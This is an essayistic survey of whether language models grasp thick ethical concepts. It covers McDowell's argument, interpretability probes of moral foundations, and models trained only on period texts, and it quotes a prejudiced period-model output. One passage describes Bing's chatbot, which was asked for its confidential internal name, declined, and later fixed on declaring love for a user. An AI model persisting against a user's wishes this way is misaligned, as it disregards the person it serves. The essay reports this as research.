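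Collins and Thorne describe this failure themselves, under the name *overshadowing*. When a vast amount of writing gives one answer to a standard problem, a model may give that answer even when a changed detail makes it absurd. In one example they cite, GPT-4o was told that a dead cat had gone into a box with a radioactive isotope, and it put the chance of finding the cat alive at 50 percent, as in Schrödinger's thought experiment. Overshadowing would be a serious fault in a social critic, because applying an ideal to a new case means noticing the detail that makes the case new. The most famous ideals also have the most writing about them, which would make overshadowing more likely.

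The claim that models improve because human writing catches up is harder to establish. Collins and Thorne predict that models will handle the apocalypse puzzle within a year or two of its publication. But a model with better general reasoning would handle it too, so success would not show which explanation was right. A fairer test would use unpublished puzzles, or compare an older and a newer training method on the same corpus. Collins tried a version in which the doors were opaque but the goats had defecated on their way in, and ChatGPT handled it perfectly. It is unlikely that anyone had published that version, so the result counts against the simplest form of the claim. Collins and Thorne say that how the model did it "remains a puzzle".

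Collins and Thorne accept that better training and larger models bring some real improvement, but they write that models fail as soon as people ask new kinds of questions that the written corpus does not discuss. That statement is now too strong. In 2026 AI systems proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and no corpus contained those proofs. Collins and Thorne make an exception for what they call hypernormal science, in which researchers agree so completely on methods that progress consists of solving set puzzles. Finding a proof that generations of experts had missed is more than routine puzzle-solving, even if mathematics may seem to fit the exception because its standards of proof are so uniform.

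The proofs are weaker evidence about whether a model could find a new reading of an ideal. A computer can check a formal proof line by line without relying on anyone's sense of what the proof means. This comes close to the hope Taylor described of breaking out of the hermeneutical circle with procedures so explicit that a machine could carry them out. Such a check also gives developers a clear signal for reinforcement learning. But no program can verify Amos's claim that the laws against oppression outrank the laws of worship. The claim rests on other passages and other readings. Only people who share enough of the tradition to see why the question matters can weigh them, and they often disagree.

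## What word prediction recovers of a tradition's value concepts

Weighing rival readings of a tradition requires a command of its value words, many of which both describe and evaluate. To call a soldier courageous is to say that the soldier faced danger and to praise the soldier for it. Philosophers call the ideas behind such words thick concepts, in contrast to thin concepts such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", which evaluate but describe very little. The British philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the label in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, he seems to have adapted it from Ryle and Geertz's notion of thick description, which need not involve evaluation.

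Thick concepts often belong to a particular way of life. "Chaste" serves a purpose only where people hold a certain kind of sexual morality, and two societies may understand courage so differently that they have separate concepts of it. A connected critic has to apply such concepts to new cases, as Amos did with oppression, and a language model would have to do the same.

### McDowell's argument

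The best-known reason for doubting that an outsider could identify what a value concept applies to without sharing the value comes from the philosopher John McDowell. In 1981 he argued against non-cognitivists, who hold that moral judgments express attitudes rather than beliefs that could be true or false. Many non-cognitivists divide a thick concept into a description and an attitude. Croom (2010), in *Thick Concepts, Non-Cognitivism, and Wittgenstein's Rule-Following Considerations*, gives the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of an imaginary people, the Kumi, and their word "gopa". When the Kumi see someone kill a member of another group in the face of danger, they conclude that the act is gopa, and then that they should glory in it. On this account the first conclusion is a description and the second is an attitude, so a visitor who found these killings horrible could still identify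 them as well as any of the Kumi.

McDowell denied that real value concepts work like this. His argument has four steps:

1. Suppose a value concept consists of a neutral description, which settles what the word applies to, and an attitude toward whatever fits the description.
2. An outsider could then master the word's extension, meaning the set of things it applies to, by learning the description alone. The outsider would not need to understand why members admire or condemn those things.
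3. No outsider could do that.
4. So the concept does not divide into these two parts.

"Master" here means being able to apply the term correctly in new cases and recognize mistakes, which a list of past uses would not enable anyone to do. Interpretive access requires nearly the same ability of a model.

Most of the dispute is about step 3. Croom supports it by testing a neutral description of courage, "strength and determination in the face of conflict". Someone who slaps crying babies in a hospital room so that he can read in quiet fits this description, but nobody would call him courageous. A defender could add that the act must not be inappropriately foolish or degrading, but then the description would no longer be neutral, because deciding what is inappropriate takes a sense of value. Aesthetic words have the same problem. A small piece of rotting flesh is small, pale and fragile, as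 many delicate things are, but it isn't delicate.

These examples show only that short descriptions fail, and a much longer one might succeed. People struggle to say what all the ways of being cruel have in common without using the idea of cruelty, but a description could exist even if nobody could state it. A language model doesn't have to state the description, and its billions of parameters could encode one far too long for anyone to write down.

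### Shapelessness

McDowell's defenders have a stronger thesis, *shapelessness*, that would also exclude hidden descriptions. A hidden description would be a neutral one that matches "cruel" exactly without being any part of what the word means. Researchers might one day discover such a description, just as they discovered that water is H2O long after people had begun using the word "water" correctly. According to shapelessness, there is none to discover, because the things a value word covers have no real similarity that anyone could express in neutral terms. Cruel acts, for example, would have nothing in common that distinguishes them from other acts except their cruelty.

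One objection to shapelessness is that people learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new ones, so the examples must have something in common. Defenders agree, but say that the similarity is itself evaluative and that only someone who sees the point of the concept can follow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shapelessness would be false if someone could master a value word using non-evaluative similarities alone. A program that learns from examples therefore looks like a way to test the thesis.

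The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* points out that McDowell's argument counts against any view on which a thick concept covers exactly the same things as some neutral description, but not against views on which the evaluation helps to settle what the word covers. Stephan Burton proposes one such view, on which "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Putting oneself ahead of two people may not be selfish, even if putting oneself ahead of seven would be. The neutral part of the definition doesn't settle which instances are bad, so a person also needs some general sense of good and bad to apply the word.

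A model might extend a tradition's concepts in this way, by combining a rough description with a general sense of what is bad. This is risky for a would-be connected critic, because that general sense could come from other societies. The model would then apply the tradition's word by those societies' standards, and would often be right by luck, since societies agree about many cases.

### Williams's observer

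Williams accepted McDowell's argument but did not conclude that only members can use a society's concepts. He thought that an anthropologist who wants to predict how people will use a word like "chaste" must at least "grasp imaginatively" its evaluative point. The anthropologist has to imagine accepting that point but need not actually accept it. This sympathetic observer is much like Walzer's outsider, who enters imaginatively into local practices. McDowell's argument excludes only an outsider who does not try to see things from the members' perspective at all.

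Williams also described a *hypertraditional society*, which is as homogeneous and unreflective as a society can be. Its members think about ethics entirely in thick concepts. They can know that an act falls under one of these concepts without ever having asked whether such acts are good. If members start to ask, they may give up the traditional concept and, with it, the knowledge it made possible. Williams concluded that in ethics "reflection can destroy knowledge". Other philosophers reply that people who reflect can keep the concept and use it for a new purpose, perhaps to criticize what it once praised.

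Social critics have to reflect on their society's practices, so if Williams is right, they endanger the concepts they argue with. The example of Amos supports Williams's opponents, since Amos questioned how Israel ranked its obligations and still had full use of its concepts. A language model could learn little from the writings of a hypertraditional society, which would leave its shared concepts unexplained, but reflective societies write a great deal about theirs. A modern English corpus contains uses of "lewd" by people who mean it, people who put it in ironic quotation marks, and people who think everyone should stop using it.

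### What success in new cases would show

The outsider in McDowell's argument has only neutral descriptions to go on. A language model has somewhat more, because its pretraining corpus also records how members of a tradition praise, scold, mock and excuse one another. The model would predict these reactions better if it represented what the members care about. Whether it could predict them well without caring about the same things is a further question, which bears on whether someone must belong to a tradition to criticize it from within.

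If a model applies a thick concept correctly in cases that seem new, there are three possible explanations. The model may track the concept's evaluative point, at least well enough to predict members' judgments, as Williams's anthropologist does. It may have found a neutral pattern that covers the right cases, which would mean that shapelessness is false for that concept. Or the training corpus may have contained those cases or very similar ones.

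"Lewd" is a good word for a test, since the notion really only has a life within a particular kind of sexual morality. An outsider might suppose that it applies to any overt sexual display. Imagine a researcher who asks a model how members of a conservative church would judge four incidents:

- **The camera.** A man exposes himself during a parish meeting held by video call.
- **The witness.** At the judge's request, a woman repeats in court the obscene gesture that a stranger made into her doorbell camera.
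- **The hymn.** A guest at a christening slows down a recording of a hymn until the singer seems to be panting, and plays it to embarrass the godmother.
- **The mop.** A dancer at a strip club, dressed in overalls, mops the stage after closing time.

Different ways of deciding lead to different answers:

| What the model relies on | Camera | Witness | Hymn | Mop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words associated with sex | lewd | lewd | not lewd | lewd |
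| The rule "overt sexual display" | lewd | lewd | not lewd | not lewd |
| The members' evaluative point | lewd | not lewd | lewd | not lewd |
| A habit of not condemning anyone | not lewd | not lewd | not lewd | not lewd |

The camera case is easy, so a correct answer to it shows little by itself. A model that also condemns the dancer is probably responding to vocabulary, and one that clears the dancer but condemns the witness is probably applying the outsider's rule. Four answers of "not lewd" would be hard to interpret, because people who reject this sexual morality tend to avoid the word and post-training may have given the model the same reluctance. The researcher therefore has to ask the model what church members would say, not ask for its own verdict. The verdicts in the third row are also guesses, so before scoring any model, the researcher would need to collect judgments from actual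 members and note where they disagree.

Even a perfect score would not show that the model tracks the evaluative point, because the neutral rule "sexual suggestion that the people present did not ask for" also gives the right answer in all four cases. The researcher would need a fifth case that breaks this rule, such as a couple who put on an explicit show for friends who had asked to see it. Church members would presumably still call that lewd. Someone could then propose another neutral rule, and the researcher could look for a case that breaks that one too. If a model kept agreeing with members through many such rounds, it would be harder to believe that it was following any simple neutral rule. If the researcher eventually found a neutral rule that no case could break, that would be evidence against shapelessness, at least for "lewd".

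The reasons a model gives for its verdicts would be further evidence of interpretive access. A church member could explain that the trick with the hymn brings sex into a ceremony held for a child. A model that reached the right verdict and gave a reason members recognized would have more of what interpretive access requires than one that only sorted the cases correctly.

### Tests of models' judgments

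Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024), in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, studied politeness, a thick concept, in a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Microsoft's Bing chatbot, whose internal name was Sydney. When Roose asked for this name, the chatbot declined, apologized and explained that the information was confidential. In American English, an apology and an explanation are the accepted way to soften a refusal. Roose repeatedly ignored the chatbot's questions about himself, which breaks the same conventions. Jones and colleagues infer that language models have fairly robust representations of the social and cultural side of language.

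The conversation was new, so the chatbot could not have memorized it. But apologetic refusals are among the most common formulas in English, and a model could learn them without learning what politeness is for. Later in the same conversation, the chatbot declared its love for Roose, who could not get it to change the subject and gave up. This shows that a model can learn many of the forms of politeness and still fail at their purpose, which is to show consideration for the other person. A single conversation with an early chatbot can't settle what current models have learned, however.

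More recent studies examine models' moral judgments in different languages. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compared models' judgments in several languages with the values expressed by native speakers of each. The two matched only in some cases. The models' judgments were also similar across culturally distant languages, which suggests that the models were not simply reproducing each community's values.

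*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) tested nine models on moral questions in English and Chinese, and separately controlled which language the models reasoned in. Changing the reasoning language shifted the verdicts by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for changing the language of the question. The models gave more weight to equality when reasoning in English and to loyalty when reasoning in Chinese, so they had evidently learned to connect different concerns with the two languages. The size of the shift doesn't show whether their judgments in Chinese came any closer to those of Chinese speakers.

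Both studies measured the models' own moral verdicts, which are weak evidence of what the models know about a community's values. Researchers testing interpretive access would instead ask the models how the community's members would judge, as in the church example, and would use the community's own value words.

### Moral concepts inside models

Researchers can also look inside a model. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a simple classifier that uses these numbers to detect some feature of the text. It computes

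score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. Researchers adjust w and b until sentences with the feature score above zero and other sentences score below it. The weights then define a direction in the space of possible activations, along which the two kinds of sentence differ. Researchers compare two directions by their cosine, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles, meaning that they have nothing in common.

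Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained such probes on OLMo models, an earlier generation of the Olmo family. The main model has about 1.5 billion parameters and had only been pretrained. The probes were based on moral foundations theory, a psychological theory that moral judgment draws on concerns with care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and liberty. Each of these six foundations had 40 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair raised the moral concern, and the other was neutral but similar in length, structure and topic. The probes were trained on 32 pairs per foundation and scored almost perfectly on the other eight.

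The six directions had a mean cosine of 0.26. A value near 1 would have suggested that the model had only a general detector of moral content, and a value near 0 would have suggested that it represented six unrelated topics. Reblitz-Richardson also built six probes in the same way for non-moral features (sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic), and their mean cosine was 0.013. The moral foundations therefore share something in the model that an arbitrary set of features does not. The shared part appeared early in pretraining. Averaged over the more reliable layers, the cosine was 0.06 before training, rose to 0.34 by step 5,000 and then fell slowly to 0.29 by step 36,000.

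The shared part might be evaluation, which would be interesting for McDowell's argument, but it might also be emotional charge, because sentences about cruelty and betrayal are more upsetting than their neutral partners. Only one of the six comparison probes, the one for sentiment, concerned feeling, so the comparison could not have revealed a component common to all emotional text. Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges this and identifies the missing control as a set of emotional but non-moral sentences.

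Moral foundations theory also predicts that the foundations form two sets. Care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity bind people into groups. The OLMo models showed no sign of this division, but the statistical test could not have detected it. Six foundations divide into two sets of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten, which is too often to meet the usual standard of one in twenty.

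In the same study, an algorithm sorted the moral sentences into clusters by their activations, without being told the foundations. The clusters hardly matched the theory, with a best agreement of 0.03 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The foundations are easy to find in the model for someone who looks for them, but they are not the main way its activations differ between moral sentences.

Reblitz-Richardson also trained probes on moral dilemmas that each set one foundation against another. In one, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more of agony. The direction for each type of dilemma overlapped more with its own two foundations than with others (0.118 against 0.044) and drew on the two about equally. Reblitz-Richardson takes this to mean that the model represents the moral tension and not a judgment already made. But the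 probes were trained only to tell dilemmas from neutral text, which would not have brought out a judgment even if the model had one. The result therefore does not show whether the model could rank two commitments as Amos did.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, studied 14 larger Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They used another language model to help write about 200 scenarios for each of five foundations, and found each foundation's direction by subtracting average activations. They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labeled by foundation. In all seven models that had only been pretrained, every direction separated the labeled posts from the comparison posts, though some did so only modestly. The weakest reported direction, measured at its best layer, would rank a labeled post above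 a comparison post slightly more than 55 percent of the time, when chance is 50 percent. Post-training strengthened some directions and weakened others. For example, care became easier to separate in the smaller Llama model, while all five foundations became harder to separate in the smallest Qwen model.

A probe can show that a model contains information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether models use these directions, Yu and colleagues added each one to a model's activations while it answered a standard questionnaire about moral values. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. This is good evidence that the directions affect models' answers about values. But a model could rate loyalty as more important without being any better at recognizing disloyalty in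 a new case.

Yu and colleagues conclude that a structure of several distinct moral concerns can emerge from language alone. The models appear to have learned these distinctions in pretraining, but the researchers chose the five categories before looking for them. The clustering result from the OLMo models is a reason to doubt that a model would divide morality the same way without preset categories.

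Both studies give only indirect evidence about a tradition's own concepts. The texts were in English, and language models wrote many of the example sentences, so the examples may partly reflect those models' stereotypes of each foundation. Psychologists in the United States developed the taxonomy, although they have since tested it in other countries. The models were small by the standards of late 2026, and the directions were derived from so few sentences that they depend heavily on which sentences a researcher picks. When Reblitz-Richardson derived the directions again from an independent set of scenarios, each foundation's new direction had a cosine of at most 0.21 with its old one. Within the new set, directions for different foundations had a mean cosine of at least 0.42. That set had only five scenarios per foundation and used the same neutral sentences for every foundation, which exaggerates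 the similarity between foundations, but a direction labeled "care" still evidently represents much besides care.

The foundations are also too general to be a tradition's value concepts. A Catholic and an orthodox Hindu may both care about sanctity but disagree about nearly everything it requires. A probe for sanctity could work equally well on the writings of both, and would not show whether a model could tell what either would consider a desecration.

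In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) examined the general sense of good and bad that a model might rely on when it extends such concepts. People distinguish between moral, grammatical and economic goodness, so they can recognize that a sentence describing a terrible act is well formed. In some models, moral value influenced judgments of grammar and economic worth more than it does in people. When Cho and colleagues removed the activation vectors associated with morality, this excess influence disappeared. A model with this fault could misjudge a thick concept even with the right description, because it would apply the wrong kind of badness. For example, it might rate a breach of ritual as less serious than the tradition's members do because nobody suffered.

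The same technique could test McDowell's argument. A researcher could remove a model's moral vectors and ask again which incidents the church members would call lewd. If the model's answers still matched the members' judgments about the witness and the hymn, it would not have needed those vectors to apply the concept, and a neutral pattern would be the more likely explanation for its answers. If it went back to labeling every overt sexual display lewd, its grasp of the concept would seem to have depended on evaluation, as McDowell held. The researcher would also have to remove unrelated vectors of the same size separately, to check that any damage came from losing the moral ones.

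## Models trained only on the writings of one period

The models in these experiments were trained on texts from many societies and centuries. If one of them judges lewdness as a conservative church would, nobody can tell whether it learned the concept from the church's members or from the critics, historians and satirists whose writings were probably also in its corpus. A *period model*, a language model trained only on texts written before a chosen date, removes part of this uncertainty. If a model whose corpus ends in 1913 criticizes a practice of that year, the criticism can't have come from a later historian. Period models are the closest thing to a direct test of whether a culture's own writings give access to its ideals.

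### Building a period model

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) present the largest of four recent examples. They trained talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They chose that date because works published through 1930 are out of copyright in the United States. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) present TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens from 1700 to 1913. Almost 98 percent of that text comes from books in Harvard's library.

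The other two are smaller and not in English. Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, trained three Polish models of 47, 107 and 349 million parameters on about 3.1 billion words printed between 1800 and 1918, mostly in periodicals. Renting the hardware for all three cost about $104. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, trained a model of 983 million parameters on 12,262 Classical Chinese books composed before 1840, some of them more than two thousand years old. A cutoff date excludes only later writing, so a period model may have learned from many periods.

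Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. TypewriterLM could describe the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced the leak to a serial that the library had dated by the year it began. Kocur excluded Polish documents containing words such as "hitler" and "gestapo", but could not use "stalin", which was a surname in the press of 1914. Liu's sources had no publication dates, so Liu first dated many books by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This method assigned the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the Liang dynasty of the sixth century. Liu then had a modern language model date the books from their titles, catalog entries and opening characters, and trained again. When prompted with "The fire-wheel carriage is", the first model wrote that this was what is now called a train, while the second wrote that the name came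 from the force of fire.

Liu also measured where the new model's knowledge ends, using chronicles compiled after 1840 that describe events from before and after that year. Relative to a modern model, the new model needed 38 percent more bits per character to predict accounts of events after 1840 than accounts of events up to 1820. Other modern models showed no such rise. But the rise had already started with events of the 1820s, because the official chronicles of the reign that began in 1821 date from 1856. A period model's knowledge therefore ends where its sources run out, which may be earlier than the date in its name.

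Luo and colleagues tested several English period models on 1,744 historical events. Even with lenient scoring, the models correctly described fewer than 1 percent of the events after their cutoffs. They also failed to recall most earlier events. Talkie gave the right year and correct details for 34.5 percent of them, and TypewriterLM for at most 6.2 percent.

Leaked values are a more serious problem than leaked facts for the study of social criticism. Talkie can describe the United Nations, which is obviously a leak because its training texts should end in 1930. But a later attitude to race or women's work could be mistaken for a period writer's dissent. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their tests might miss such leaks.

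Scanning errors also damage the text. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription tools make fewer mistakes but sometimes insert modern facts. Kocur checked 20 passages by hand and could not repair nine, in some cases because the scanner had merged two newspaper columns line by line. A model can still learn vocabulary from such a page, but it probably learns less about how a writer reasoned from a principle to a complaint.

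The usual post-training would teach a period model modern manners and opinions. To avoid this, Levine and colleagues took the first instructions and responses used to train Talkie from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks, encyclopedias and books of fables. They then had Anthropic's model Claude rate Talkie's answers and trained Talkie toward the higher-rated ones. They admit that this made its behavior anachronistic, and an earlier version spoke in listicles after this training.

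Luo and colleagues were stricter about TypewriterLM's post-training data. Each response uses only words from the historical passage it draws on, plus a few function words such as "the" and "thou". This keeps out modern vocabulary, but modern models still helped choose which responses were good enough to include.

When Kocur gave the largest Polish model the start of a sentence about the fall of the Berlin Wall, it completed the sentence with the year 1896 and a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It also dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669 and treated the union as a dynastic one. Both times, it replaced something unfamiliar with the nearest familiar thing. A critic who did this with a new injustice would miss what was new about it, but a model this small is weak evidence of what a larger one would do.

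### The Chronologic benchmark

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, tested whether models can write and reason as English-speaking people did between 1831 and 1930. Their benchmark has 866 questions based on 187 texts, and nearly all the correct answers are passages from those texts. They avoided famous authors and looked for less common perspectives, including those of women, a formerly enslaved man, and writers published in Bombay and Tokyo. The questions fall into three groups:

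- **Cloze (359 questions).** The model supplies a missing phrase, sentence or topic sentence.
- **Generation (273).** The model writes a short passage suited to a given social context, or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel.
- **Knowledge and inference (234).** The model supplies facts or solves textbook problems. In 62 of these questions it should decline to answer, for instance when someone asks a radio handbook of 1924 about an antenna invented in the 1940s.

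Each question comes with a frame that describes a source and often a standpoint. One asks how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, and the correct answer is that of Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. Basu wrote that Indians had taken the lead themselves, with a college founded long before Macaulay's memorandum. One of the wrong answers comes from a colonial government report of 1882, which credits Macaulay. Both answers are authentic opinions from the period, so a model that had learned only how people wrote about India at the time could not choose between them.

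For models whose probabilities they could inspect, Underwood and colleagues compared the probability of the real answer with those of three to seven wrong ones. The Brier score measures how far these probabilities are from the truth, so lower is better. The other columns give the percentage of questions on which the model assigned the real answer the highest probability.

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Brier score |
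|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, pretrained | 39.5 | 24.9 | 44.0 | 0.1574 |
| Talkie, post-trained | 37.4 | 23.8 | 25.1 | 0.1593 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, fine-tuned on period text | 36.2 | 14.9 | 34.4 | 0.1601 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 10.8 | 8.8 | 38.0 | 0.1607 |
| Qwen 3.5 35B | 12.6 | 8.0 | 37.1 | 0.1623 |
| Talkie's web twin | 18.2 | 13.6 | 34.1 | 0.1627 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.6 | 9.5 | 37.0 | 0.1628 |

Talkie did best in every column. Its web twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation but learned from modern web pages, so Talkie's advantage over it must come from the corpus. The advantage is partly stylistic, since a modern model assigns modern wording a higher probability. Underwood and colleagues argue that style carries meaning too. An 1888 medical textbook called the heartbeat the "real cause" of blood flow, implying a single cause, whereas a current model wrote "primary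 driver", which allows for others. Still, Talkie ranked the real answer highest on only a quarter of the generation questions, not much better than guessing.

The other method lets a model write its own answer. For 520 of the questions, Claude judged whether the answer was at least as good as the real one. For the other 346, including all the generation questions, Claude compared the answer with several real and wrong answers, choosing each time which fitted the context better. Underwood and colleagues then estimated a strength θ for each answer with the Bradley–Terry model, which resembles the rating system in chess:

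P(answer i beats answer j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ_i − θ_j)))

An answer one unit stronger than another wins 73 percent of the time. The strengths were converted to scores so that a real period passage would average 90. One question was how an American army engineer would have compared two kinds of coastal gun in 1861. GPT-4o scored about 16 out of 100, probably because it wrote that both kinds would coexist until rifled guns matured, which an engineer in 1861 could not have known. Human readers agreed with the ranking in 68.9 percent of the pairs they saw, about as often as they agreed with one another.

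Underwood and colleagues trained two smaller models to judge the style of the answers. Date fidelity measures how well the answers match the style of the intended date. The error in years is positive when the answers sound too recent. Authenticity measures whether they read like human writing of the period, though Underwood and colleagues advise against giving this score much weight.

| Model | Cloze | Generation | Knowledge | Date fidelity | Error in years | Authenticity |
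|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie, pretrained | 1.5 | 12.6 | 20.3 | 54.4 | 30.2 | 32.6 |
| Talkie, post-trained | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 | 87.7 | 12.6 | 32.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.3 | 13.2 | 25.5 | 4.8 | 105.2 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 19.1 | 20.2 | 50.2 | 13.8 | 84.2 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.8 | 60.9 | 98.2 | 76.7 | 14.9 | 27.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 85.7 | 66.6 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 6.6 | 24.0 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 | 19.6 | 79.1 | 5.7 |
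| GPT-4.1 | 65.6 | 44.0 | 68.9 | 65.8 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on period text | 38.9 | 53.8 | 62.7 | 98.9 | 2.9 | 88.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89.9 | 68.0 | 93.1 | 94.2 | −1.9 | 28.1 |
| GPT-5.4, wrong frames | 83.7 | 54.3 | 85.9 | 91.0 | −3.9 | 26.9 |
| GPT-5.6 | 91.0 | 71.7 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 6.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 | 99.3 | 4.0 | 23.7 |

By this measure, modern models asked to play a part speak from a specific standpoint much better than Talkie. GPT-5.6 scored more than twice as high as Talkie on generation. When Underwood and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the right questions with the wrong frames, its generation score fell by almost 14 points, so it had been using the frames to choose a standpoint. They did not report this experiment for Talkie. Benjamin Breen, a historian they cite, has argued that training on nineteenth-century text does not by itself give a model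 a coherent vantage point. This makes sense, because Talkie's corpus contains writing by both Basu and the colonial government and doesn't favor either.

The comparison is also between a small model and much more capable ones. Talkie scored higher on generation than Qwen 2.5 72B, which has over five times as many parameters. It also scored higher than GPT-4o, but by less than the 11 points needed for a statistically reliable difference. A larger period model with better post-training might do much better, but no such model has been given the test.

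The best modern models still exaggerate whatever differs from present-day norms. Characters in their nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where real ones would not, and the women are too pious. Outsiders to a tradition make this kind of mistake, and its members would notice it at once. But reasoning models could usually spot the fault, choosing the real answer over a poor one they had written themselves 71 to 84 percent of the time. Underwood and colleagues therefore suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from more self-critical modern models rather than from models with no knowledge of later events. They connect this with Gadamer's fusion of horizons.

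### Texts and minds

Some researchers want period models to show how people thought as well as how they wrote. In 2024 Michael Varnum and colleagues proposed using them as simulated participants in psychological studies of populations that no longer exist. They hoped the models would reproduce the "collective mentality" of the people whose writings they were trained on. Underwood and colleagues, citing Thierry Poibeau, object that a model of texts may not capture how their writers thought. People leave much of what they think out of print, and most people in 1850 published nothing. A model may also blur the differences among those who did publish.

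The objection is strong against simulated participants, who are supposed to stand in for individuals with private feelings and habits. It is weaker against interpretive access, because a society professes its ideals in public. A sermon or a constitution is direct evidence of those ideals even if its author was insincere. But a critic also has to know how far conduct falls short of the ideals, and published writing is less direct evidence of that.

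In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study people living now. They randomly assigned 240 people to talk with either Talkie or GPT-5.5. The participants then predicted whether their model would call various morally contested situations good, bad or neither, and what reasons it would give. Many people believe that morals have declined, although surveys suggest otherwise. Talking with Talkie weakened this belief more than talking with GPT-5.5 did.

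Yakura and colleagues state that the interaction does not establish what people in 1930 believed. The experiment shows that a period model can change how people see the past, but Talkie could have had the same effect by making the period seem harsher than it was.

### Ideals and prejudices in the same record

A society's writings contain its prejudices as well as its ideals, and a period model learns both. Kocur prompted two of the Polish models with the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", a province of Austria-Hungary with a large Jewish population. The 107-million-parameter model continued with a hostile stereotype of the time, a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million-parameter model produced text in the style of a demographic report, with invented figures. The text put the number of foreign Jews in Galicia at 700,000 and, a few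 lines later, the number of Jews in the whole province at 82,000.

The prompt had named the topic, so Kocur also gave the larger model 2,577 neutral openings. About 12 percent of its continuations mentioned a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of those and judged three to be prejudiced, which is too few for a reliable rate. Five modern language models applied the same written criterion to about 300 continuations, and the share classified as prejudiced ranged from 6.3 to 39.9 percent depending on the model. If current models' classifications of prejudice in old newspaper prose differ this much, none of them can simply sort a corpus into ideals and prejudices.

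Kocur chose not to suppress such output, reasoning that it shows the model has learned how people wrote in the period and that historians need it. Filtering the corpus would also have defeated the purpose of a test of interpretation, because someone would first have had to decide which of the period's beliefs were its real ideals.

Pretraining text doesn't come with labels that separate ideals from prejudices, and learning to predict an often-repeated prejudice lowers the loss just as well as learning to predict an ideal. But people use ideals and prejudices differently in argument, and a model could learn the difference from text. People swear oaths to their ideals, praise the dead for living up to them, and accuse opponents of betraying them. They more often take a prejudice for granted as a fact about what some group is like. The passage about the tavern-keeper appeals to sobriety and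 fitness for public service, both respectable ideals of the time, and shows prejudice in assuming that a Jewish innkeeper must lack them.

A connected critic would keep the ideals and attack the assumption, and could have used Polish literature to do so. Adam Mickiewicz's *Pan Tadeusz* (1834), the Polish national epic, praises Jankiel, a Jewish innkeeper and one of its most admired characters, for loving Poland as a Pole does. A critic in 1900 could have asked readers who revered the poem why they wrote about Jewish innkeepers as they did. A model that cited Jankiel in reply to the newspaper column would be using one part of the record to judge another.

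The Polish models are too weak to show whether a period model could do this. They cannot take instructions, and Kocur reports that even the largest loses track of how one character addresses another within a single speech. Their antisemitic continuations don't show that a period model couldn't do it, because each model was continuing the kind of column that such a headline usually introduced, and nobody had asked it to assess the column.

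### What a period critic would have to do

A better test would be to ask the model whether a practice accepted in its period was right, without mentioning any ideal that counts against it. The model would have to find a standard in its own tradition, explain why the practice violates it, and answer the defense that people in that society would have offered. Historians could then check whether the standard appears in the corpus and whether people of the time used it with that meaning.

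Finding criticism that is not already in the model's training data is harder. In 1852 the abolitionist Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked what the Fourth of July could mean to a slave, and held Americans to their own Declaration of Independence. Training a model only on American writing up to 1851 would exclude that speech, but abolitionists had been quoting the Declaration against slavery for decades, and the corpus would include their works. Researchers could train a second model without those works, but its corpus would still contain replies from defenders of slavery, who often restated the argument to reject it.

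Matched pairs of small models take little computing power to train. Liu trained three 294-million-parameter models that differed only in their corpora, each in about four hours on one processor. But models of that size can hardly produce a sustained argument. Talkie is better at conversation, but its post-training relied on Claude's ratings, so if it condemned a custom of 1930, the disapproval might come from those ratings. A convincing test would need a model at least as large as Talkie, with post-training closer to TypewriterLM's.

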